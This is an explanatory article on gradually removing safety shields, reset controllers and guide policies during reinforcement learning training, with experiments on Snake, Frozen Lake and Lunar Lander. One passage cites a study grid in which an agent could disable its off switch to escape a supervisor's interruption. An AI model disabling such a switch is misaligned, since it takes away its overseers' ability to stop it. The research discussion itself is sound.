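# Gradually withdrawing safety supervisors during reinforcement learning training

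## What is a training supervisor, and why take it away?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. A program learning chess can lose a hundred thousand games without damage, but a walking robot learning on a real floor can break when it falls. Engineers therefore often add a safeguard during training, which may block dangerous actions, rescue the learner after a mistake, or temporarily act in its place. Eventually they must decide what to do with the safeguard, and one option is to reduce its influence step by step until the learner acts alone.

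Such a safeguard, automatic or human, is a *supervisor*. The word has nothing to do with supervised learning, which means training on labelled examples.

### The learning problem

At each time step the learner observes a *state* (where the robot is, how fast it moves) and chooses an *action* (turn, brake). The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and returns a numerical *reward*. A *policy*, written π, is the learner's rule for choosing actions in each state. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process.

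The learner tries to maximise its *return*, usually defined as the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*). With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. The *value* of a policy is its average return. Many algorithms also train a *critic*, a second component that estimates the return each action will bring.

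Nothing in this set-up keeps the learner out of danger. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the remedies into shaping the reward so that dangerous behaviour scores badly, adding a second quantity called cost, and blocking unsafe actions as they come. The cost approach has a standard formal model, the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), around which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, organise their review of the field:

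$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here r is the reward at step t, c is the cost at that step, and d is the limit, or safety budget. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all random outcomes. Reward and cost are summed separately, so no amount of reward makes up for exceeding the limit.

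*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple version without discounting. Entering an unsafe state has a cost of 1, and everything else has a cost of 0. Unsafe states also end the episode (one attempt at the task, from start to finish), so the expected cost is the probability that an attempt ends in an unsafe state. A limit of 0.01 would allow this in one of every hundred attempts on average.

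The limit applies to the final policy. Turchetta and colleagues point out that several methods for solving CMDPs find a nearly safe policy but violate the constraint many times during training. These violations hardly matter in a simulator, but on hardware or near people they can cause damage or injury, and supervisors are meant to prevent them.

### Shields, reset controllers and guides

Turchetta and colleagues explain their method by comparing it to teaching a child to ride a bicycle. Parents first fit training wheels, later run alongside ready to catch the child, then allow free riding with elbow and knee guards, and finally let the child ride as adults do. The child moves to the next stage after riding well enough at the current one. The analogy can cover the main types of supervisor.

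A *shield* stops a mistake before it happens. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two kinds. A *preemptive* shield acts before the learner chooses. At every step it removes the unsafe actions from the available options, and the learner picks from the rest. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the learner has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Later authors mostly call these *pre-shielding* and *post-shielding*.

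Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give both in compact form. Let risk(s, a) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the learner takes action a in state s and then behaves as safely as possible. Let δ be the highest risk the designer will accept. Then:

- pre-shield: offer the set of actions with risk(s, a) ≤ δ;
- post-shield: execute a if risk(s, a) ≤ δ, and otherwise execute a fallback action, such as braking.

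A shield that judges each action by assuming the learner "behaves as safely as possible" afterwards can let risk accumulate. Könighofer and colleagues describe a four-step problem in which a risky action leads to disaster with probability 0.1 each time, and a harmless action is always available. A shield with a threshold of 0.1 permits the risky action at every step, because the learner could always choose the harmless one afterwards. A learner that takes the risky action all four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of disaster. Only a shield that tolerates no risk gives an absolute guarantee, and only if its model of the environment is right.

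To compute these risks, the shield needs a model that predicts future states. In one example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller runs the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never overflow, the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds, and up to two litres flow in per second. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because a valve opened at 94 would have to stay open for three seconds, which could bring the level to 100.

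Robots usually choose continuous quantities such as velocities, so a shield cannot give them a list of allowed actions. Roboticists instead use *safety filters*, often built on a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is positive where the robot is safe, such as its distance to an obstacle minus a margin. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) use a filter that picks the action closest to the learner's proposal that still satisfies ḣ + αh ≥ 0, where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The robot may therefore approach an obstacle quickly from far away, but may not come any closer once it reaches the edge of the margin, where h is zero.

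A *reset controller* lets a mistake begin and then undoes it, as the running parent does. Turchetta and colleagues define it by a set of trigger states and a rule for where the learner goes when it enters one. The trigger states have to surround the unsafe states, so that the learner is always rescued before it reaches harm. Their paper describes a *soft reset*, which puts the learner back where it was one step earlier, and a harsher *hard reset*, which sends it back to the start. The controller's designer needs to know how to prevent harm but doesn't need to know how to perform the task.

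A *guide policy* does have to know how to cycle. It is an already trained policy that takes the learner's place for part of the time, like an adult steering from the front seat of a tandem. A human can do the same job. Alshiekh and colleagues trace an older line of work in which a teacher, usually a person, gives advice when the learner needs it or when the teacher sees a catastrophe coming. If the guide acts with probability β and the learner otherwise, the *behaviour policy*, meaning the mixture that actually chooses actions during training, is

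$$\pi_{\text{behaviour}} = \beta\,\pi_{\text{guide}} + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{learner}}$$

At β = 1 the child is a passenger.

Interventions and violations need separate counts for every type of supervisor. An *intervention* occurs when the supervisor replaces the learner's action or moves the learner to a safe state. A *violation* is an event that breaks the safety rule in the real environment. A good supervisor intervenes to prevent violations, so a learner with no violations may still have needed constant intervention.

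### When training ends

Some designers never take the supervisor away. Alshiekh and colleagues intended their post-posed shield, which replaces the learner's unsafe actions, to be permanent. Such a shield may teach the learner little about avoiding those actions. The designer can punish the learner for choosing an unsafe action, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy will be free of unsafe actions. The designer can instead credit the unsafe action with the reward its replacement earned, but then the learner has no reason to avoid it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on in both cases.

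Other researchers see an advantage in keeping the supervisor permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training and deploying with the same filter does not reduce eventual performance, provided the filter prevents every violation and restricts the learner no more than necessary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the learner adapts to it and avoids needless overrides.

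*Sudden removal* means switching the supervisor off in one step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained behind a filter may rely on it. For example, Gadipudi and colleagues used a standard algorithm to train simulated robot teams behind a filter. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

Gradual withdrawal follows a *withdrawal schedule*, a rule for how the supervisor's influence falls over training. The schedule may depend on elapsed training time or on the learner's results, and in curriculum induction a program learns the schedule itself. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tried a simple schedule in which the probability of applying the shield fell from 1 to 0. The learner began to experience the consequences of some of its unsafe choices while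 the shield still blocked most of them. Each unsafe choice that the shield doesn't block can cause a real safety violation.

### Reasons to withdraw

The most compelling reason to take a supervisor away is that some safeguards cannot be used outside the laboratory. Turchetta and colleagues assume this in their method and give the example of motion-capture cameras, which track a robot's position precisely enough to prevent collisions. They add that a safety controller practical enough to use after training would probably be part of the agent already.

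In other cases the supervisor could be kept after training, but running it is demanding. The filter of Gadipudi and colleagues needs the state and proposed action of every robot in the team, and solves one joint optimisation problem at every control step. Twenty robots form 190 pairs, each with its own constraint. Solving the problem takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available per step, while the learned policy alone takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot. For humanoid robots, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, cite limited onboard computing power and noisy estimates of the robot's own state as reasons not to run a filter on the robot. They filter actions only in simulation, and report that the resulting policy let a real humanoid avoid obstacles and climb stairs without a filter.

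A shield can also be too cautious. Carr and colleagues mention shields that forbid states which are "unfortunate but not safety-critical". Könighofer and colleagues tested shields on a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone take the long way around a building, which lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a crash within twenty steps let it fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and got a higher reward than with the strict shield or no shield. This result supports loosening the shield at least as much as removing it. Excess caution is a reason for complete withdrawal only when nobody can build a better shield.

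Carr and colleagues also suggest that withdrawing the shield may simplify formal analysis, though their experiments did not measure this. Some tools can prove properties of a neural network mathematically, and without a shield the proof needs to cover only the network. But a shield provides its own guarantee, so without it, any guarantee has to come from a proof about the network.

### Internalised safety, and what a schedule can reduce

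All these reasons assume that the learner can stay safe without the supervisor. A learner has *internalised safety* when its own policy respects the safety rule with no supervisor present. Yang and colleagues use "internalised" this way for policies that stay safe without a runtime filter.

A reset controller changes the CMDP's transition probabilities, because what happens next in a trigger state depends on the rescue instead of the learner's action. A policy trained in this altered environment can keep its expected cost under d there and still far exceed d in the original environment. Internalised safety means staying under d in the original environment, and a safe record under supervision does not establish this, since the supervisor may be the reason the policy stayed safe.

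Schemes for training an agent to act without a supervisor differ mainly in what they gradually reduce, and not all of them steadily give the agent more freedom. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) describes phasing in a shield during training while lowering the risk threshold from 0.5 to 0.125. Könighofer and colleagues describe the opposite, a shield that relaxes as the agent becomes proficient.

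| What the schedule reduces | On the bicycle | In training |
|---|---|---|
| How often the supervisor acts | The parent holds the handlebar on fewer and fewer rides | Carr and colleagues lower the probability of applying the shield from 1 to 0 |
| How forgiving its rescue is | After a wobble the child goes back to the gate, no longer just a metre | Turchetta and colleagues move from soft resets to hard resets |
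| How long it holds control | The adult on the tandem steers for a shorter part of each trip | A guide policy acts for fewer steps of each episode |
| How strict its threshold is | The bicycle may lean further before the hand pulls | The accepted risk δ rises, so the shield permits more actions |
| How strongly the learner is pulled towards it | The parent insists less on "do it the way I do" | The training objective gives less weight to imitating the supervisor; Gadipudi and colleagues have such a weight in theirs |

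## Why can a learner trained under full protection fail without it?

Suppose a robot comes to a junction. A detour pays a reward of 8 every time. A ledge pays 10 with probability 0.8, and otherwise the robot falls, for a reward of −100. With no supervisor, the average reward for taking the ledge is

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-100) = -12$$

so the robot should take the detour.

Now add a supervisor that catches every fall and puts the robot back at the junction free of charge. The robot can try again until it gets across. Ignoring discounting, the value V of choosing the ledge satisfies

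$$V = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times V$$

which gives V = 10. The ledge now beats the detour, and a learner that works perfectly will choose it. If an engineer then removes the supervisor in one step, the same policy still heads for the ledge, and one attempt in five ends in a fall.

The learning algorithm made no mistake, because under supervision the ledge really is the better route. The robot needs one rescue for every four successful crossings, on average, and receives no penalty for it. Discounting barely lowers the ledge's value, which is still about 9.8 if each rescue takes one time step and γ is 0.9. The ledge is better only because the robot can try again after a rescue. If the supervisor caught the robot but ended the episode with no reward, the ledge would be worth 8, the same as the detour.

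### Blocked actions leave no evidence

A shield that blocks the ledge causes a different problem. The robot takes the detour because it has no alternative, and it never learns how bad a fall is. If the learner keeps its value estimates in a table, the entry for the ledge stays at the initial value the programmer chose. If it uses a neural network, the estimate depends on what the network has learned about similar actions. Either estimate could be above 8.

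Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied the general case in which the environment may receive a different action from the one the policy chose. One of their results concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state and prefers the action with the highest estimate. After each step it adjusts the estimate for the executed action a in state s towards

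$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over all actions available there, including those a supervisor would override. Langlois and Everitt prove that this procedure ends with the best policy for the *unmodified* environment, as if the supervisor had never existed.

That would be ideal for a supervisor that will be withdrawn. But the proof requires the learner to execute every action in every state infinitely often, and a shield that always blocks the ledge prevents this. Random exploration does not guarantee it either, because the shield overrides random choices too.

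### Which action gets the reward?

When a supervisor replaces an action, the training program has to decide which of the two to store with the outcome. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, write one option as

$$\big(x,\; u_{\text{proposed}},\; f(x, u_{\text{safe}}),\; R(x, u_{\text{safe}})\big)$$

Here x is the current state, f gives the next state and R gives the reward. The stored data therefore pairs the learner's proposed action with the next state and reward that the filter's safe action produced. On-policy algorithms have to store data this way because they learn only from the current policy's choices. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from other policies' choices, so they can store the safe action instead.

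A drone flying towards a wall shows how the first kind of record misleads. Suppose the drone is half a metre from its safety margin, where the filter limits its approach speed to 0.5 metres per second. Whether the policy proposes 1 metre per second or 3, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5. Both proposals lead to the same next state and reward, so the critic gives them the same value as a gentle approach. Without the filter, a proposal of 3 makes the drone fly towards the wall at 3 metres per second.

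Gadipudi and colleagues call this *action aliasing*, a term they take from earlier work, and use it to explain why their robot teams collided in 98% of episodes without the filter. They trained the teams with soft actor-critic, which pushes the policy towards whatever action its critic scores highest. The critic can overvalue unsafe proposals because the filter prevented their consequences during training.

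*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends assigning the reward to the action the shield chose. This stops the learner from crediting its unsafe action with the reward for the shield's action, but it also leaves the learner with no data about the unsafe action.

What the learner ignores also depends on whether the designer records the actions the agent chose or the actions that were executed. Langlois and Everitt tested this in two small simulated grids. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made later moves likely to be random. Q-learning, updating on executed actions, left the off switch alone but also drank the whisky, because it ignored both kinds of interference. If the designer recorded the agent's original choices in the whisky grid, the algorithm would treat the random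 moves as part of the environment and learn to avoid the bottle. This is a reason to record executed actions when a supervisor is temporary, so that the learner doesn't come to treat rescue as part of the environment.

### States the learner has never visited

Even a learner with accurate records can fail, because good supervision keeps it away from the most dangerous states. If a parent always steadies the bicycle at a ten-degree lean, the child never practises recovering from fifteen. When the child rides alone, a small error that the parent would have corrected may tip the bicycle to fifteen degrees.

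Gadipudi and colleagues had this problem with their robot teams. They switched to implicit Q-learning, which learns only from actions in the stored data, in their case the safe actions the filter had executed. This avoids overvaluing unsafe proposals, but they considered it insufficient because the data contained too few near-collisions. So they also generated artificial situations in which robots were moving towards nearby walls or each other, computed the filter's response to each, and trained the policy to imitate it. No robot had to enter those situations during training. With both changes, policies that used only local observations had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without the filter on the training scenes.

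Their filter could demonstrate what to do in any situation they constructed. A supervisor that can only return the learner to an earlier state cannot provide these demonstrations.

All these difficulties come from a mismatch between training and use, which can also occur when a learner trains without protection and is then used with it. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added a filter to a small drone's controller that had trained without one, the drone tracked its path poorly. A controller trained with the filter flew more smoothly.

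### An experiment with the game Snake

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a learner can pick up a safety rule while a shield protects it. They used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake through corridors and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before the opponent finishes. A player can also win by cutting the other snake off so that it crashes. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie.

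The learner chooses a corridor at each crossing. As the snake approaches the crossing, the shield uses a model of how the opponent moves to calculate the lowest possible probability of a collision within the next 15 steps for each corridor. It then blocks any corridor whose probability exceeds a fixed limit. If every corridor exceeds the limit, the shield allows the safest one.

The main experiments used deep Q-learning, which estimates the values with a neural network. Each learner trained for 270,000 steps under one of four conditions:

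- no shield;
- an ordinary shield with a risk limit of 1%, which blocked actions without comment;
- an *informed* shield with the same 1% limit, which also gave the learner a reward of −100 for each blocked action;
- an informed shield with a limit of 50%, which blocked only very dangerous actions.

The researchers paused training every 10,000 steps and ran the current policy for 1,000 games without a shield, recording the reward and the number of games lost to a collision. These tests measured how much of the safety rule the policy had learned by then.

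The experiment was repeated with two reward schemes. A "conservative" learner received 30 for an apple, 100 for winning by eating apples and −100 for a loss or a tie, with nothing for cutting off the opponent. A "reckless" learner received 10 for an apple, 100 for any win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. This second scheme encouraged the learner to go near the other snake.

During training, every shielded learner earned more reward than the unshielded one, under both schemes. But when tested without a shield, the conservative learner that had trained without one clearly outperformed those trained with one and had fewer collisions. The learner trained with the ordinary shield had failed to learn the safety rule. The pattern was even stronger among the reckless learners.

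After training, Könighofer and colleagues ran each reckless policy for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 games with the 1% shield:

| Training condition | Average reward, no shield in test | Wins, no shield in test | Average reward, shield in test | Wins, shield in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.13 | 870 | 95.97 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield, 1% limit | 39.06 | 698 | 93.26 | 906 |
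| Informed shield, 1% limit | 60.28 | 776 | 97.50 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% limit | 45.05 | 741 | 96.89 | 925 |

The four policies perform almost identically when tested with a shield. Without it, the policy trained behind the ordinary shield wins 208 fewer games, while the policy that never had a shield wins only 43 fewer.

The shielded learners' tactics resemble the robot's choice of the ledge. All three tried to win by cutting off the other snake rather than by eating apples and keeping their distance. Attacking is dangerous because it brings the snake close to its opponent, but the shield removed most of that danger during training.

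Wins are an imperfect measure of safety, since a snake can also lose because its opponent eats faster. With the 1% shield in the test, snakes could lose only this way. The table describes one trained policy per condition. Over a thousand games, the gap between 870 and 698 wins is larger than luck in the games would explain, but a second training run could have produced somewhat different policies. The same pattern appeared under two reward schemes and on two maps, which makes the main finding more credible, though only for this game.

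### How far did informed shields help?

The researchers introduced the informed shield to supply the missing consequences. Ordinarily, a learner that is kept out of a dangerous corridor gets no reward for it, good or bad. With an informed shield, the learner still stays on the safe path, but it lowers its estimate for every corridor the shield has blocked, without having to crash there. This is one form of *intervention penalty*, a penalty the learner receives when the supervisor has to act.

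For the conservative learner, the informed shield with the 1% limit partly worked. It led to significantly fewer collisions in the unshielded tests than the ordinary shield did. With the 50% limit, the learner did not learn the rule. But the learner earned slightly less reward during training with the 1% limit, because the shield kept the snake from apples whenever reaching them carried even a small risk, and the opponent finished first more often.

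The strict informed shield raised the reckless learner's unshielded wins from 698 to 776, less than half of the way to the 870 reached with unshielded training. The permissive version raised them to 741. The 35-win difference between the two versions is not much more than chance could produce over 1,000 games, so the table is weak evidence that strictness mattered for this learner.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield's penalty may come too early. An unshielded learner loses 100 points when its snake crashes. With the informed shield, it loses 100 points when the snake tries to enter a corridor that might lead to a crash many moves later. That could make it harder to learn what the danger is.

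The size of the penalty may be a further problem. Under a 1% limit, a corridor with a 2% risk of collision brings the same −100 penalty as one where a collision is nearly certain. If the only possible loss is the 100 points for a crash, the average loss in the first corridor is about 2 points. The learner can infer the shield's limit from the penalty, but cannot distinguish slight risks from severe ones.

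Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training. Their data supports this for a shield that works at full strength until it is switched off, the only kind of removal they tested. The learner trained without a shield did best when tested without one because it had crashed and lost points throughout training. Gradual withdrawal is meant to provide some of that experience with fewer crashes.

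## How can a teacher learn which safeguards to use and when to change them?

A designer with several safeguards must decide what order to use them in and when to switch. In Curriculum Induction for Safe Reinforcement Learning (CISR), a method by Turchetta and colleagues, a program called the *teacher* learns this by trial and error. It picks a schedule for one learner, called a *student*, and uses that student's final performance to pick a schedule for the next. The teacher does not know how to perform the task and has no model of the environment. An engineer gives it a fixed set of reset controllers, and it chooses which one is active at each stage of training.

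### How a reset controller changes the student's problem

The trigger states of controller i form a set D_i. A *reset distribution*, T_i, gives the probability that the student lands in each possible safe state after a rescue. Turchetta and colleagues call the pair of D_i and T_i an *intervention*, so they use the word for the safeguard itself, not for a single rescue.

With the controller switched on, the student moves from state s to state s′ with probability

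$$P_i(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} T_i(s' \mid s) & \text{if } s \text{ is a trigger state} \\ P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where P holds the original probabilities.

A rescue gives the student a reward of zero, so it costs nothing directly. Free rescues are what made the ledge attractive to the robot at the junction. To prevent this, the student has to maximise its return while keeping two averages per episode under limits that the teacher sets:

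$$\mathbb{E}[\text{visits to unsafe states}] \le \kappa_i \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{visits to trigger states}] \le \tau_i$$

A τ of 0.1 allows one rescue in every ten episodes on average. A student that exceeds the limit still gets its rescue, but the training algorithm charges for it. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used learning algorithm, maximises the reward minus a price λ for each rescue, and a second algorithm raises λ while the student is over its limit. At the junction, the value of the ledge becomes

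$$V = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (V - \lambda), \quad \text{so} \quad V = 10 - \lambda/4$$

The detour is worth 8, so the robot switches to it once the price of a rescue rises above 8.

### Two guarantees and their assumptions

Turchetta and colleagues prove two propositions, one about the time after training and one about training itself.

The first, *eventual safety*, uses κ, the failure rate that the designer accepts in the original environment. If τ_i + κ_i ≤ κ, every policy that meets both of the student's limits under supervision also has a failure rate of at most κ without the supervisor.

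The proof splits each episode at the first trigger state. The controller does nothing before that point, so the student is equally likely to reach a trigger state with or without it. The average number of rescues per episode is at most τ_i, so the probability of needing at least one is also at most τ_i. Without the controller, each episode that reaches a trigger state can add at most one failure, because unsafe states end the episode. Episodes that never reach a trigger state run identically in both environments, and at most a fraction κ_i of all episodes fail without reaching one. The probability of failure without the controller is therefore at most τ_i + κ_i.

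Suppose the robot at the junction has a limit of τ = 0.1 and picks the ledge 45% of the time. After each rescue it chooses again, and it needs just under 0.1 rescues per episode on average. Without a supervisor, it falls in 0.45 × 0.2 = 9% of its attempts. The proposition holds, but a limit of 0.1 still allows a considerable risk of falling.

The term κ_i covers unsafe states that the trigger states do not enclose. A peer reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues had objected that a student might avoid every trigger state and still reach an unsafe state.

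Under the second proposition, *learning safety*, the student commits no violations during training if two conditions hold. The trigger states must include every unsafe state, and no single step may lead from outside the trigger set to an unsafe state. The student must therefore enter a trigger state before it can reach an unsafe one, and from there the controller moves it out of the trigger set. The proof works for any policy, including that of an untrained student.

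So safety depends on the engineer placing the trigger states correctly during training, and on the student's policy meeting its limits afterwards. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the learning algorithm finds a policy within the limits whenever one exists, and that training lasts long enough for it to do so under at least one of the controllers. PPO with a neural network is not guaranteed to find such a policy.

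The same reviewer asked how an engineer could enclose all the unsafe states without knowing how the environment behaves. Turchetta and colleagues accept that the engineer may need approximate knowledge of the environment near those states. They cite stall prevention and collision avoidance in aircraft as systems that come near to perfect protection. The reviewer also complained that many of the rescues teleport the student to a safe place. This is easy in a simulator, but a safeguard on a physical robot has to move the robot there.

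### How the teacher finds a schedule

Training under CISR goes through the following loop:

1. The teacher takes a new, untrained student and switches on the first controller in its schedule.
2. The student trains for one unit, a fixed number of time steps.
3. The teacher measures the student's average return under the current controller, and how far its rescue rate is above or below the limit.
4. If the return is above one threshold and the rescue figure is below another, the teacher switches to the next controller. The student keeps its policy and its value estimates.
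5. After the last unit, the teacher records how well the student performs, adjusts the schedule, and starts again with a new student.

Learning which safeguards to use and when to change them is, in general, a hard planning problem, because the teacher cannot see the student's policy and has to infer its progress from a few statistics. The experiments use a much simpler version. A schedule with at most K changes needs K + 1 controllers and two thresholds per change, or 3K + 1 parameters in total. The Frozen Lake experiment allowed two changes, giving seven parameters, and the Lunar Lander experiment allowed one, giving four.

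GP-UCB searches for good values using Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or computation. It fits a statistical model to the schedules tried so far and their results. For each untried schedule, the model predicts a score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The algorithm next tries the schedule with the highest sum of the predicted score and a multiple of the uncertainty, so it favours schedules whose predicted scores are high or uncertain.

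Step 5 is itself a safety risk, since a student may be unsafe when the teacher tests it. The general method uses a special controller to protect students during tests. In the experiments, however, Turchetta and colleagues measured final performance directly in the original environment, reasoning that training was over. The students used to tune the teacher were therefore also tested without protection, and the published counts of training failures leave out those tests.

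### Frozen Lake: soft resets first, then hard ones

In Frozen Lake, a standard test problem, the student crosses a grid of slippery ice to reach a goal. Turchetta and colleagues used a 10-by-10 map with many lakes. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 6, every other step gives a reward of −0.01, and entering a lake ends the episode. The student sees the map but not the trigger states.

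The teacher had three controllers. Two were soft resets with a rescue limit of 0.1. One triggered one tile from a lake, and the other triggered two tiles away. The third was a hard reset that triggered one tile from a lake and had a rescue limit of zero.

The teacher tuned its schedule on 30 students, ten with random schedules and twenty with schedules that GP-UCB proposed. It then trained ten new students with the best schedule it had found. Turchetta and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times and tested the students without supervision.

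Students that trained only under the hard reset never reached the goal, because the map had so many lakes that nearly every attempt to explore sent them back to the start. Soft resets let students find the goal, but their success rates levelled off at 85% with the one-tile reset and 83% with the two-tile reset. Under a soft reset, a student loses only a single step for a mistake, so these students had little reason to keep well away from the lakes. Students succeeded 96% of the time under the best schedule, which used a soft reset until they had found their way to the goal and then switched to the hard reset.

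Students that trained with no supervisor succeeded 77% of the time, and each failed about 3,076 times during training. No student with a supervisor failed during training, as the second proposition predicts when trigger states surround every lake.

Under this schedule, rescues become rarer only if the student learns to avoid the states that trigger them. The hard reset has the same trigger states as the one-tile soft reset, so switching from that soft reset to the hard one changes only where the student lands and how many rescues it may use. When training ends, the controller is removed all at once. The schedule prepares the student for this by making a mistake under supervision almost as bad for it as a mistake without supervision. A hard reset sends the student back to the start, so it loses all its progress, much as it would if the episode had ended.

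### Lunar Lander: few training failures, many test failures

Lunar Lander simulates a spacecraft landing on the Moon. The ground is rugged and changes with every episode, except for a flat landing pad in the middle. The student observes its position, speed and tilt but not its height above the ground, so the pad is the only place it can land safely.

Turchetta and colleagues gave the teacher two controllers, *Narrow* and *Wide*, each of which keeps the craft inside a funnel-shaped region above the pad. When the craft crosses the funnel's wall, the controller stops it, sets it upright and moves it back inside. Narrow has steep walls and acts almost as soon as the craft drifts sideways off the pad. Wide has gently sloping walls and lets the craft drift much further while it is still high up. Directly above the pad, both act when the craft comes in too fast or too tilted for its height.

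Students learned quickly under Narrow but then stopped improving, because they never saw most of the space around the pad. They learned slowly under Wide. The best schedule switched from Narrow to Wide. Unlike the change in Frozen Lake, this switch gives the student more freedom, because Wide has fewer trigger states, but the teacher still responds every time the student enters one.

Turchetta and colleagues also tested whether the schedule that the teacher had tuned on the original students worked for two other kinds of student. One group had noisy position sensors, with a typical error of 2.5% of the width of the pad. The other had smaller neural networks, with one hidden layer instead of two.

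| Training condition | Failures in training, original student | Failures in tests, original student | Failures in tests, noisy student | Failures in tests, one-layer student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned schedule | 1.6 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 6.6% |
| Narrow only | 1.0 | 30.0% | 32.4% | 15.9% |
| Wide only | 3.4 | 17.6% | 14.0% | 17.6% |
| No supervisor | 1,228.8 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 6.1% |

The tuned schedule cut training failures by a factor of almost 800. A few failures remained, so the funnels do not quite meet the conditions for learning safety. Narrow had the fewest training failures for the original student but by far the worst test result.

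A student trained with the tuned schedule still failed in about a tenth of its test attempts. Turchetta and colleagues tested for 200,000 time steps, and a well-trained student needs 150 to 250 steps to land, so testing included roughly a thousand attempts and about a hundred failures. During training, the same kind of student had failed once or twice in 1.5 million steps.

The supervisor is not the only reason for this, since students that trained with no supervisor failed nearly as often. The gap between 10.5% and 7.9% is also uncertain. When Turchetta and colleagues repeated the procedure three times, students trained on the tuned schedule succeeded 89.2% of the time and unsupervised students 88.5%, a difference within the spread between repetitions. For the noisy and one-layer students, unsupervised training did two or three points better. The tuned schedule thus left students about as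 safe as unsupervised training, which does not produce a safe pilot on this task.

These results are consistent with eventual safety, which applies only to policies that meet the student's limits. A neural network is not guaranteed to meet those limits within a fixed training period.

The transfer results matter because tuning a schedule takes so much training. For Lunar Lander, the teacher tried 14 schedules with ten students each, which took 140 students and 210 million time steps before training the first student that counts in the results. A reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues complained that the evaluation hid this extra training. If a schedule works for students other than those it was tuned on, an engineer could tune it once, in simulation or on cheap robots, and use it on expensive ones. The experiment gives this some support, because the noisy and one-layer students failed in testing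 about as often as students trained without supervision. But the noisy students trained for a third longer and under a higher maximum penalty for rescues. The experiment also tested all the students on the same task with the same two controllers.

### An independent reproduction

The same reviewer suspected that a simple rule of thumb might do as well as the tuned schedule, because the teacher had only one or two changes to make. Sextro and Loos later made a similar comparison in *An Interactive Introduction to Curriculum Induction*. They ran CISR on Frozen Lake and on *Frozen Smiley*, a somewhat larger map of their own, alongside two schedules that ignore how the student is doing.

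The first, *Back*, moves the student back by a fixed number of steps at every rescue. The second, *Incremental*, lengthens the resets as training goes on. In the nth training unit it moves the student back by n/2ˣ steps, rounded up, so the resets lengthen more slowly when x is larger. The table gives the share of unsupervised test episodes in which students reached the goal.

| Training condition | Turchetta and colleagues, Frozen Lake | Sextro and Loos, Frozen Lake | Sextro and Loos, Frozen Smiley |
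|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned schedule | 96.0% | 74.3% | 87.9% |
| One-tile soft reset | 85.0% | 82.0% | 59.7% |
| Hard reset | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No supervisor | 76.8% | 64.1% | 74.1% |
| Back, best setting | not tested | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Incremental, best setting | not tested | 88.6% | 88.6% |

Sextro and Loos reproduced parts of the original result. Every supervised student completed training without a failure, while unsupervised students failed thousands of times. Students trained with only the hard reset again learned nothing. But the tuned schedule did much worse than in the original, and on Frozen Lake it did worse than the plain soft reset it was meant to improve on. Sextro and Loos do not explain the drop.

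Back, which never changes during training, performed best on both maps. This weakens the idea that a safeguard has to change in stages. Back's reset of six or eight steps is harsher than a soft reset and milder than a return to the start, and on these maps a well-chosen fixed severity was enough. The soft-then-hard schedule may have worked in the original experiment partly because the teacher had no option of intermediate severity.

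The comparison gives the simple schedules an advantage, because Sextro and Loos tried nine settings for Back and five for Incremental and reported the best for each map. The best settings also differed between the maps (six steps back on Frozen Lake and eight on Frozen Smiley), so a hand-made schedule needs tuning too. If each of the nine settings for Back took ten students, as in the main comparison, tuning Back used 90 students, while the teacher used 30.

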